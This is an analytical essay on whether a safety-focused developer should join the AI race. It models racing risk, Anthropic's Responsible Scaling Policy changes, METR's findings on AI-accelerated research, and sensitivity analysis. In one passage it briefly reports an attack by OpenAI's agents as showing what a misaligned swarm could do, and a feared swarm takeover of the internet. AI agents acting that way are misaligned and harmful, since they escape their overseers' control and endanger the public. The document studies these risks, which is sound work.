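The harm from a catastrophe, D, no longer cancels out of the choice between leading and following if a player thinks its own system has a lower catastrophe probability than its rival's. With q₁ for the player's own system and q₂ for the rival's, leading is better than following by

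(1 − q₁)V − I + D(q₂ − q₁)

where V is the value of AGI and I is the cost of deploying it. The last term is the "saviour premium", the expected harm that the player believes it prevents by going first. The player therefore deploys once

V > [I − D(q₂ − q₁)] / (1 − q₁)

If I = 1, D = 9 and q₁ = 20 percent, a player that thinks its rival's system is equally risky deploys when V exceeds 1.25. If it puts the rival's risk at 25 percent, the threshold drops to about 0.69. With D = 90, the same 5-point difference makes the threshold negative, so the player would deploy a system that was worthless to it just to stop the rival from deploying first. A player that thinks its rival's system is riskier therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

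If the player is right about both risks and the rival is about to deploy, going first makes the world safer. But both players may think they are the safer one, and at most one of them can be right. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as company heads who have each justified pushing ahead by the belief that they are better at safety than their rivals.

A developer that hurries to deploy first can also lose the safety advantage that justified hurrying. In Tan's model, a system is safe with probability 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research improves safety. Suppose that a developer's system would have an 80 percent chance of being safe after two years of research, and its rival is about to deploy a system with a 75 percent chance. If the developer deploys after 18 months to get in first, its system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe,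 so it would have done better to let the rival go ahead.

Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to finish a safe system before others finish an unsafe one. He says the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which applies the argument for finishing first to countries. A developer has an interest in thinking well of itself and badly of its competitors, so it could guard against this bias by asking outsiders to estimate the risks that it and its rival pose.

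### Whether rivals follow

If a careful developer seldom wins, most of its effect has to come from influencing its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Competitors can adopt published safety methods, and they may have to match good practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

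Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries slightly that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think they should. That would give other companies a false impression of what attracts recruits.

The best test of the premise is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. It required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping to make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

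In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees, although he is critical of the company elsewhere. Such frameworks later helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules under the European Union's AI Act.

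This is good evidence that rivals can follow a careful developer, but Anthropic may not be the only cause. The British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar frameworks anyway. A company can also adopt a framework without becoming much safer, for example by setting thresholds that rarely require action. Anthropic's report that some companies have introduced classifiers like its own is stronger evidence, because classifiers change what a model will help people do.

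### The 2026 change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a less binding one. Version 3.0 separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry would need to take. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk reports every three to six months are meant to show any gaps between the company's own measures and its recommendations for the industry. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

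Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

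Some of the later safeguards also seemed out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will release models when it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. Khlaaf says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it is open for business.

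Anthropic rewrote its safety policy before reaching the levels where the policy would have been hardest to keep, so rivals have reason to doubt its next promise. Rivals respond to a commitment only if they believe it, so the change weakens the premise that a careful developer makes its rivals safer. The change also leaves more to the company's judgment, which affects how safe its own systems will be.

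In Anthropic's defense, a promise that no company could keep alone was never very credible. The company says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. Announcing the change openly also damages trust less than quietly breaking a promise would have.

### When a cautious entrant helps

More firms usually make a race riskier, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public entrant can improve outcomes in some environments. The Harris School of Public Policy summary describes a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed, which could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Switzerland is pursuing a similar model, according to the summary.

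These cases differ mainly in the entrant's aims and in how rivals respond to them. An ordinary firm enters to win, so its rivals have to hurry to stay ahead. A public project that visibly gives up speed for safety puts less pressure on rivals, and its victory would be less dangerous.

A further extension of the Armstrong model shows how much the entrant's aims matter. The table compares an ordinary entrant with one that has credibly committed to full safety, assuming as before that μ = 1, e = 1 and nobody knows any team's capability.

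| Teams already racing | Risk with no newcomer | Risk after an ordinary team joins | Risk after a fully safe team joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 75% |

An ordinary newcomer always raises the risk. A fully safe newcomer also raises it when joining a lone developer, because that developer previously had no reason to cut corners. In other cases, it leaves the risk almost unchanged. For example, when it joins two teams, they lower their safety levels from 0.50 to 0.48, but the newcomer wins about 4 percent of races, and these safe wins offset the risk added by the other teams.

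With these inputs, joining is not worthwhile even for a perfectly cautious developer. The newcomer would have to do something more, such as replace a less careful team or give its rivals safety methods that do not slow them down. A race that depended more on luck could also help, because the careful team would win more often.

Anthropic falls between an ordinary firm and a cautious public project. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but it also has to attract customers and investors. The more it behaves like an ordinary competitor, the less the result about a cautious public project entering the race supports its own decision to join.

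### How much it speeds up the race

Amodei admits to a "real tension" because a company has more influence on safety when it leads, but its lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, which induces others to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company could race to the top from second place.

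The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

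The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

This acceleration supports the premise that Anthropic has a real chance of being first, but it also makes the premise about speed harder to defend. If capability advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work on each level, unless AI speeds up their research too. METR measured how AI affects Anthropic's progress but didn't measure Anthropic's effect on other developers. The industry might have accelerated just as much without Anthropic.

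Anthropic's influence on its rivals' speed depends partly on what it publishes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information may slow rivals down, which supports the premise about speed. But the race to the top relies on openness, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding information for safety or to protect its commercial lead.

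METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) bears on whether a careful developer can judge its own risks. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. The company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic said in an amended filing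 on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

### What company heads want everyone to do

Amodei's two essays on pacing suggest what the head of a self-described careful developer thinks the company can and cannot do alone. In September, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

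He also explained why he had not favored slowing down in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have helped little. He thinks another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, speeding up the race does more harm today than it did in 2023, so the premise about speed has become more important since Anthropic joined.

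In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced AI development.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The law that Amodei proposes would require everyone to observe a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly measures how much more restraint he thinks a common rule would allow.

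Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, a laboratory that finished six weeks after two equal rivals would have a 31 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. If that is roughly right, a careful developer could delay this long several times without greatly reducing its chance of winning, but even one delay could lose it the lead if small delays matter much more than the model assumes. It is too early to tell whether any rival has slowed down in response.

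Critics suspect that Amodei's proposals serve his company. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Karpf accepts that competition is making AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares.

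A rule that slows everyone could help a leader keep its lead, and smaller companies may find audits harder to afford. But Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would have little reason to ask for either.

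Shared rules could reduce the risk of catastrophe even if every company that supported them did so out of self-interest.

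## Building an expected-utility estimate from several scenarios

Each premise in the case for joining the race can be partly true. A developer might have some chance of finishing first, be somewhat safer than its rivals, and speed up the race a little. To weigh these effects, an analyst can quantify each premise and compare expected utility with and without the developer.

The analyst first lists scenarios that cover every way the race could end and do not overlap. "A rival finishes first" and "there is a catastrophe" overlap, because both can happen in the same race. The analyst then assigns each scenario a probability and a value. Finally, the analyst re-estimates the probabilities assuming the developer takes the action, keeping the values the same. The difference between the two expected utilities is the estimated gain from the action.

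### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to show the method. A careful developer is deciding whether to join a race.

- w = 0.25 is the chance that it finishes first if it joins.
- a = 0.8 is the chance that its system is safe.
- b = 0.6 is the chance that a rival's system is safe.
- d = 0.03 is how much its presence lowers everyone's chance of safety, by making the race more hurried.
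- r = 0 is how much its example or its research raises its rivals' chance of safety.

If the developer stays out, a rival finishes first. A safe outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, whoever causes it.

| Scenario | Probability if it stays out | Probability if it joins | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer first, safe | 0% | 19.25% | 1 |
| Careful developer first, catastrophe | 0% | 5.75% | 0 |
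| Rival first, safe | 60% | 42.75% | 1 |
| Rival first, catastrophe | 40% | 32.25% | 0 |

The expected utility is 0.60 if the developer stays out and 0.62 if it joins. In symbols, the chance of a safe outcome is b without the developer and w(a − d) + (1 − w)(b + r − d) with it. Subtracting the first from the second gives

gain = w(a − b) + (1 − w)r − d

which is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.02. The developer adds 5 percentage points of safety by winning a quarter of the races that less careful rivals would have won, and takes away 3 points by adding to the hurry.

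An input's break-even value is the point at which joining stops helping and starts to harm. With the other inputs unchanged, joining breaks even if d rises to 0.05, w falls to 0.15, or the safety advantage a − b falls from 0.20 to 0.12. It also breaks even if rivals respond to the newcomer by becoming another 2.7 points less safe.

No symbol represents the premise that others will build powerful AI anyway, because that premise is built into the first column of probabilities. If, without the careful developer, the race had even a 5 percent chance of stopping peacefully, and that outcome were as good as a safe win, it would cancel the whole gain from the developer's participation.

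### What a rival's success is worth

So far, we have assumed that a safe outcome is equally good whoever achieves it. If a rival's safe win is instead worth 0.7, staying out is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Joining is worth 0.1925 + 0.4275 × 0.7, or about 0.492. The gain from joining rises from 0.02 to about 0.072, although no probability has changed.

About four-fifths of that larger gain comes from the careful developer winning instead of a rival, and a fifth from the lower risk of catastrophe. Joining can therefore raise expected utility even when it makes catastrophe more likely. If d were 0.10, for example, joining would raise the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 45 percent, but expected utility would still rise from 0.42 to about 0.44.

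The figure of 0.7 is the value of a rival's safe win on a scale where a catastrophe is 0 and the careful developer's safe win is 1. It therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe is as well as on how good each developer's win would be. In the earlier build-or-pause table, a catastrophe was worth −50, a rival's success −10 and one's own success 10, so the rival's success is worth 40/60, or 0.67, on this scale. The worse the catastrophe, the less it matters on this scale who wins. If a catastrophe were worth −500, the rival's success would be worth 0.96, and the gain from joining would shrink to about 0.027.

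No neutral party can set the value of a rival's success. A developer's leaders will probably value it less than the rival would. Anthropic argues in a paper on competition with China up to 2028 that democracies, rather than authoritarian governments, must lead in AI. That would be a reason to give a low value to a win by a Chinese developer, but not to a win by OpenAI. Someone in a country with no leading developer might see little difference between these companies. An estimate that uses only the developer's own valuation shows whether joining the race serves the developer's aims, which may differ from other people's.

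### Existing people and future generations

The value of a safe outcome also depends on whose lives count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a person-affecting standpoint, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standpoint also counts everyone who might live in the future.

People alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With safe superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as

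(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 97 percent.

That figure is very sensitive to how one values the extra years. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to some of the alternatives he considers.

| How the extra years count | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing value for longer lives | 93% |
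| 1,400 years, with later years discounted by 3 percent a year | 44% |
| The same discount, but life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| Only 60 years, all counted equally | 33% |

The acceptable risk also depends on age. With the 3 percent discount, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 76 percent, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 34 percent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would generally favor an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

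In the worked example, the standpoint matters if the careful developer changes when powerful AI arrives. Suppose joining brings it forward by one year. By Bostrom's mortality figures, about 2.5 percent of people alive would otherwise die in that year. If we count only existing people and value outcomes by their expected remaining years of life, the gain from joining rises from 0.02 to about 0.034, and it stays positive until d reaches 0.064 instead of 0.05.

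If humanity's future could last a million years, a one-year delay would use up about a millionth of it, so from an impersonal standpoint even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the delay. Bostrom notes that he has previously argued that very long delays can be best on this view if they lower existential risk. From the person-affecting standpoint, a one-year delay in the example is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of safety from 62 to at least 63.5 percent.

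From a person-affecting standpoint, some delay before launch is often best. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, the optimal wait is about four years, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is best.

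Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a developer has a system capable of superintelligence, since researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. One developer could do this alone by using up its lead. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he says leads are now only a few months. He stresses that his models do not support any particular policy on their own, since a badly designed pause could drive work into secret or military projects.

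### A race with China

Published estimates use the same method with more uncertain inputs. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) asks whether the United States should race China to build transformative AI. The model gives every probability and value a distribution and uses the Python library squigglepy for Monte Carlo sampling.

Extinction is worth 0, and a safe system built by an international project is worth 1 on average. These are the averages of the main inputs:

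| Scenario | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins the race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins the race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| US does not race, China builds AI | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international project builds AI | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The risks follow beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, and the values follow normal distributions. The value of China winning a race has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 5 percent of those draws are worse than extinction. Arrival dates for transformative AI come from a mixture of two normal distributions, centered on 2035 and 2060 for the United States and one year later for China. The country with the earlier date wins the race.

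Racing came out with an average value of 0.754, compared with 0.722 for not racing. The result surprised niplav, who had expected the opposite.

Small changes in the inputs would erase the difference of 0.032. Using the averages, not racing would be just as good if it lowered China's risk to about 11 percent instead of 15, or if a safe Chinese system built without a race were worth 0.89 instead of 0.85. In a later comment, niplav estimated the chance of doom at about 60 percent, mostly from races, and 45 percent without a race. The post used lower figures to represent a typical reader's view. If the risk is 60 percent for either winner of a race and 45 percent without one, racing is worth about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47, so niplav's own probabilities reverse the post's conclusion.

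The United States also wins only about 53 percent of the time despite its one-year lead, because the program draws each country's date separately. One country may get a date from the 2030s and the other a date from the 2060s. One reader suggested placing China a year behind the United States, give or take a year. With that lag, the United States would win about 84 percent of races and the value of racing would rise to about 0.82. niplav later linked the two countries' dates and reported no noticeable change in the results, so the revision must have left the odds closer to even than the reader's suggestion would.

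Instead of racing, the United States could try to persuade China to join an international project. If this has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected value is 0.748, slightly below that of racing. At 20 percent, it is 0.774. The post's summary gives 20 percent as the point where advocacy becomes worthwhile, but the post tested only these two probabilities, and the break-even point implied by the expected values is about 12 percent.

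The international project would finish about 20 years later than an American project in a race, and the estimate does not include any loss from that delay. By Bostrom's mortality figures, about 39 percent of people alive would die during the delay. If value is proportional to the years that existing people can expect to live, the international project's value falls from 0.98 to about 0.61, below the value of racing. From an impersonal standpoint, the international project remains by far the best option.

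### When the rival's choice depends on one's own

Several commenters on niplav's post objected that the model treats China's behavior as fixed, since it assumes China is certain to get transformative AI first if the United States does not race. One replied that each side goes faster when the other does, so China might well slow down if the United States did. This commenter had built a similar model, found that racing was bad, and could reverse the result only with contrived inputs.

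niplav accepted the point but did not know how to model it. The reader suggested giving the United States one chance of winning if it raced and another if it did not. The post's averages show how much this could matter. Suppose an American system built without racing would be no better or safer than one built in a race. Not racing would still be as good as racing if the United States finished first about 24 percent of the time.

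Another reader said the model's biggest gap was its lack of game theory. If both countries would prefer to go slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a calculation done for either country alone will favor racing. The reader also had in mind a special case in which the two players reason so similarly that each can expect the other to make the same choice. Others replied that the United States and China are far from being copies of each other, and that ordinary causal reasoning can also favor restraint when each side sees and responds to what the other does.

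Repeated play can make cooperation possible, but only under some conditions. If both developers know which round is last, each will defect in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. An uncertain ending avoids this. Suppose the earlier build-or-pause table describes one round of a longer contest, and each developer would build forever once the other had built. Building would bring a one-time gain of 4 and then a loss of 5 in every later round, so both could keep pausing if there was always at least a 44 percent chance of another round. But if one side can win the AI race for good, the loser may never get a later round in which to punish it.

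Some supporters of an international project objected that they had never proposed stopping while China continued. In their view, the United States could race until China agreed to join. In the model, racing while offering China a joint project has a higher expected utility than racing without an offer if the offer has any chance of success, provided that making it has no downside and doesn't change the race. niplav replied that the post was aimed at people who favored stopping alone, and sketched a model with negotiations. One problem with such a model is that small changes in the payoffs can greatly change which outcomes are equilibria.

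The worked example has the same weakness, because it treats w, b, r and d as separate inputs when they all depend on how developers respond to each other. In the two-team extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, if the rival believed a team's promise of full safety, the rival became more careful but the promising team became less likely to win. If r were only 0.03, the gain in the worked example would more than double, to about 0.043. A better estimate would first work out the rivals' best responses to each action and use those to set the probabilities, though it would still depend on how well the game represents the race.

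### A simulation of who controls AI

The *Game of AGI*, a simulation by the programmer crizCraig, estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. Users set an average and a spread for each input, and the program draws a million samples from normal distributions. It has no separate step for values, but its probabilities include some value judgments.

In each sample, the program first calculates the chance that the organizations controlling AGI are corrupt. Before any adjustments, this chance is N^(−4.3), where N is the number of organizations, so it is 100 percent for one organization, 5 percent for two, and less than 1 percent for three. Oversight and possible whistleblowers lower the chance. So does a slow takeoff, meaning a long period between the first AGI and a technological singularity, if it gives other groups time to build their own systems.

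If the organizations are corrupt, their safety work counts for nothing, and the risk is 1 − s, where s is the chance that AGI turns out safe by default. Otherwise the risk is

(1 − s)(1 − fm)

where m is the chance that researchers solve the alignment problem and f is safety spending as a fraction of its ideal level.

The code sets s at 95 percent on average, m at 80 percent and safety spending at $10 million a year. Ideal safety spending is $1 billion, or 1 percent of the $100 billion spent on AI, so f, the ratio of actual to ideal spending, is 0.01. The code halves m to 40 percent when there is no money for oversight. With these averages, the risk is 5 percent if the organizations are corrupt and 4.98 percent if they are not. Spending the ideal amount on safety would lower the risk from non-corrupt organizations to 3 percent.

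The result therefore depends mainly on s. With the published inputs, the average risk cannot exceed about 7 percent, allowing for the spread around s. A note at the end of crizCraig's code gives a risk of 42 percent, which must have come from different inputs. Anyone quoting the 42 percent would need to know how likely AGI was to be safe by default under those inputs.

In the *Game of AGI* simulation, adding a second developer makes the world safer because it breaks up a monopoly on power. The simulation leaves out the pressure a second developer puts on the first to hurry, conflict between AGIs, and reckless groups that get hold of the technology. According to its description, it also treats the inputs as independent and has no feedback over time. A careful developer could help by preventing a monopoly and do harm by hurrying its rivals, so an estimate that includes only one of these effects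 will be biased.

The simulation also treats corrupt control as an existential catastrophe unless AGI is safe by default. Its description calls this assumption extreme, because some corrupt organizations would do less harm than others. In the worked example, the assumption would give a safe but corrupt winner a value of 0, the same as extinction.

### Outcomes between victory and catastrophe

Estimates often leave out other ways a real race could end, such as shared control, a disaster that people survive, or a winner with only a modest advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses this simplification in its own model, in which two states have agreed to limit AI development and use devices on AI chips to check each other's compliance.

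Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. A state has no reason to cheat if

U × (1 − p) × c < 1

where U is the value of winning, p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and c is the chance that the state that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. With U = 1.5 and p = 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as c is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie themselves point out how sensitive the result is to U. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that want as much territory and resources as possible, for which U might be 2 to 10, and states that mostly want to keep what they have.

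A state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival state is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on c falls from 74 to 61 percent, because a state that cheats and loses to its rival still keeps something.

Aarne and Petrie defend treating winning and catastrophe as all-or-nothing. They argue that any mixture of better and worse outcomes can be replaced by some probability of a very good or catastrophic outcome without changing the conclusion. This is correct in expected-utility terms, since a partial disaster worth 0.5 contributes the same to the total as an even chance of complete success or complete catastrophe.

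The replacement has to be worked out separately for each action, though, because an action may change how bad disasters are as well as how likely they are. In the worked example, suppose half of the 40 percent risk without the careful developer is a partial disaster worth 0.5. Staying out is then worth 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the developer joins, the chance of a fully safe outcome rises to 62 percent as before, but the added hurry might also make disasters worse, leaving a 23 percent chance of a complete catastrophe and a 15 percent chance of a partial disaster. Joining is then worth 0.62 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.695, slightly less than staying out.

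All-or-nothing models can also leave out choices developers could make during the race. If p is above 33 percent and winning is worth 1.5, the formula implies that no state would cheat, even if certain to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state that far ahead could use some of its lead to make its system safer. A safety-focused developer could do the same, so its chance of safety, a, should depend partly on how far ahead it is.

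## Testing the estimate with sensitivity analysis and Monte Carlo sampling

The worked example used made-up inputs and put the gain from joining the race at 0.02. An analyst with real estimates would still be unsure of each one. Sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes when the inputs do. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, define it more narrowly, as tracing the uncertainty in a result back to particular inputs. They use "uncertainty analysis" for measuring only how uncertain the result is, and complain that modelers often confuse the two.

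To simplify the arithmetic, let g be the safety gap a − b, and suppose the developer does nothing to make its rivals safer, so r = 0. The gain is then wg − d, where w is the chance of finishing first and d is the harm from hurry. Suppose the analyst thinks w lies between 0.05 and 0.45, g between 0 and 0.4, and d between 0 and 0.06. The midpoints are the values in the worked example.

### Changing one input at a time

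The simplest test moves one input to each end of its range and leaves the others at their midpoints.

| Input | Range | Gain at the low end | Gain at the high end | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first, w | 0.05 to 0.45 | −0.02 | +0.06 | 0.15 |
| Safety gap, g | 0 to 0.4 | −0.03 | +0.07 | 0.12 |
| Harm from hurry, d | 0 to 0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Changing any one of the three inputs can turn the gain into a loss, and the safety gap affects the result most. The gain can fall outside the table's range of −0.03 to +0.07 when more than one input changes. If the developer is no safer than its rivals and the hurry is at its worst, the gain is −0.06. If w and g are both at their highest and the developer causes no hurry, the gain is +0.18.

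The test misses these cases because it never changes two inputs at once. The effect of w depends on the safety gap g, which statisticians call an interaction. Raising w by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the gain when g is 0.4 and nothing when g is zero.

Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Changing one input at a time from the center can reach the middle of each face, but never a corner. All the points tested lie inside a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space. Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent failed to explore combinations of inputs properly. Changing one input at a time is enough only when the model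 is linear, so that each input has the same effect whatever the others are.

### Finding break-even values

The last column of the table shows the break-even values from the worked example. The British Treasury calls this kind of figure a switching value, according to Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching values*. People can use a switching value without agreeing on an estimate. One person may think the safety gap is 0.15 and another 0.35, but both put it above the break-even value of 0.12.

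Each break-even value assumes that the other inputs are at their midpoints. If w is 0.20, g is 0.16 and d is 0.032, the gain is exactly zero, even though all three are on the favorable side of their break-even values and d is close to its midpoint. Several small unfavorable changes can therefore reduce the gain as much as one large change.

Joining helps only if wg is greater than d. This boundary is more useful than three separate numbers. If d is 0.03, a developer with a 40 percent chance of finishing first (w) needs a safety gap (g) above 0.075, while one with a 10 percent chance needs a gap above 0.30. But the boundary doesn't show how likely wg is to exceed d.

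### Drawing all the inputs at random

In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the gain, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be w = 0.10, g = 0.30 and d = 0.04, which gives a gain of −0.01. Another might be w = 0.40, g = 0.25 and d = 0.02, which gives +0.08.

If every value within a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the average gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, roughly twice the average. Nine draws in ten fall between −0.04 and +0.10. The median, about 0.012, is lower than the average because a few draws combine a good chance of winning with a large safety gap and raise the average.

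Joining helps in about 63 percent of the draws. It is tempting to read this as a 63 percent chance that joining would make the world safer, but the figure describes the ranges that the analyst chose. With independent inputs and equally likely values, it is simply the share of all the combinations in those ranges for which wg exceeds d. Other ranges give other shares:

| Ranges | Average gain | Draws in which joining helps |
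|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.020 | 63% |
| d goes up to only 0.03 | 0.035 | 80% |
| d goes up to 0.10 | 0 | 47% |
| g can be as low as −0.1 | 0.0075 | 50% |

The race is the same in every row. The last row is especially relevant to a developer that believes in its own caution. A range for g that starts at zero assumes that the developer's system is not more dangerous than its rivals'. If the range allows for a modest mistake about this, at most half the draws are helpful.

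With 10,000 draws, the computed share is already within about one percentage point of its true value for these ranges. Another million draws would make the share more precise but wouldn't test whether the ranges are right.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI's improvements to AI research could keep progress accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In the model, this happens only if AI both becomes more efficient at research and masters new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's best estimates satisfy both conditions, though they only narrowly satisfy the one for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli writes that this share "is not the probability" of such an acceleration, since the draws come from ranges meant to span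 the published evidence.

Even a uniform distribution can imply more than is known. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies a number between 0.2 and 0.4 by another between 0.3 and 0.5. If only these ranges are known, the product could be anything from 0.06 to 0.2. Drawing both numbers uniformly makes values in the middle look much more likely than values near the ends, although the ranges alone don't support this.

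The same thing happens when w multiplies g. Only about 6 percent of the draws give a gain above 0.10, although the ranges allow gains of up to 0.18. Ferson accepts that a uniform distribution may reasonably represent one unknown number, but objects to treating the output as the frequency of an event, which could make a serious risk look rare. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, similarly warns that an analyst may have no reasonable basis for choosing any particular distribution.

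### Splitting the variance among inputs

The analyst can also find out which inputs cause the spread. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient for this because it can be divided into parts. An input's share is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's exact value.

The total variance in the example is 0.00184. Both w and g have a variance of 0.0133, since their ranges are equally wide.

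| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gap, g | 0.25² × 0.0133 | 0.00083 | 45% |
| Chance of finishing first, w | 0.20² × 0.0133 | 0.00053 | 29% |
| Harm from hurry, d | 0.06²/12 | 0.00030 | 16% |
| Interaction of w and g | 0.0133 × 0.0133 | 0.00018 | 10% |

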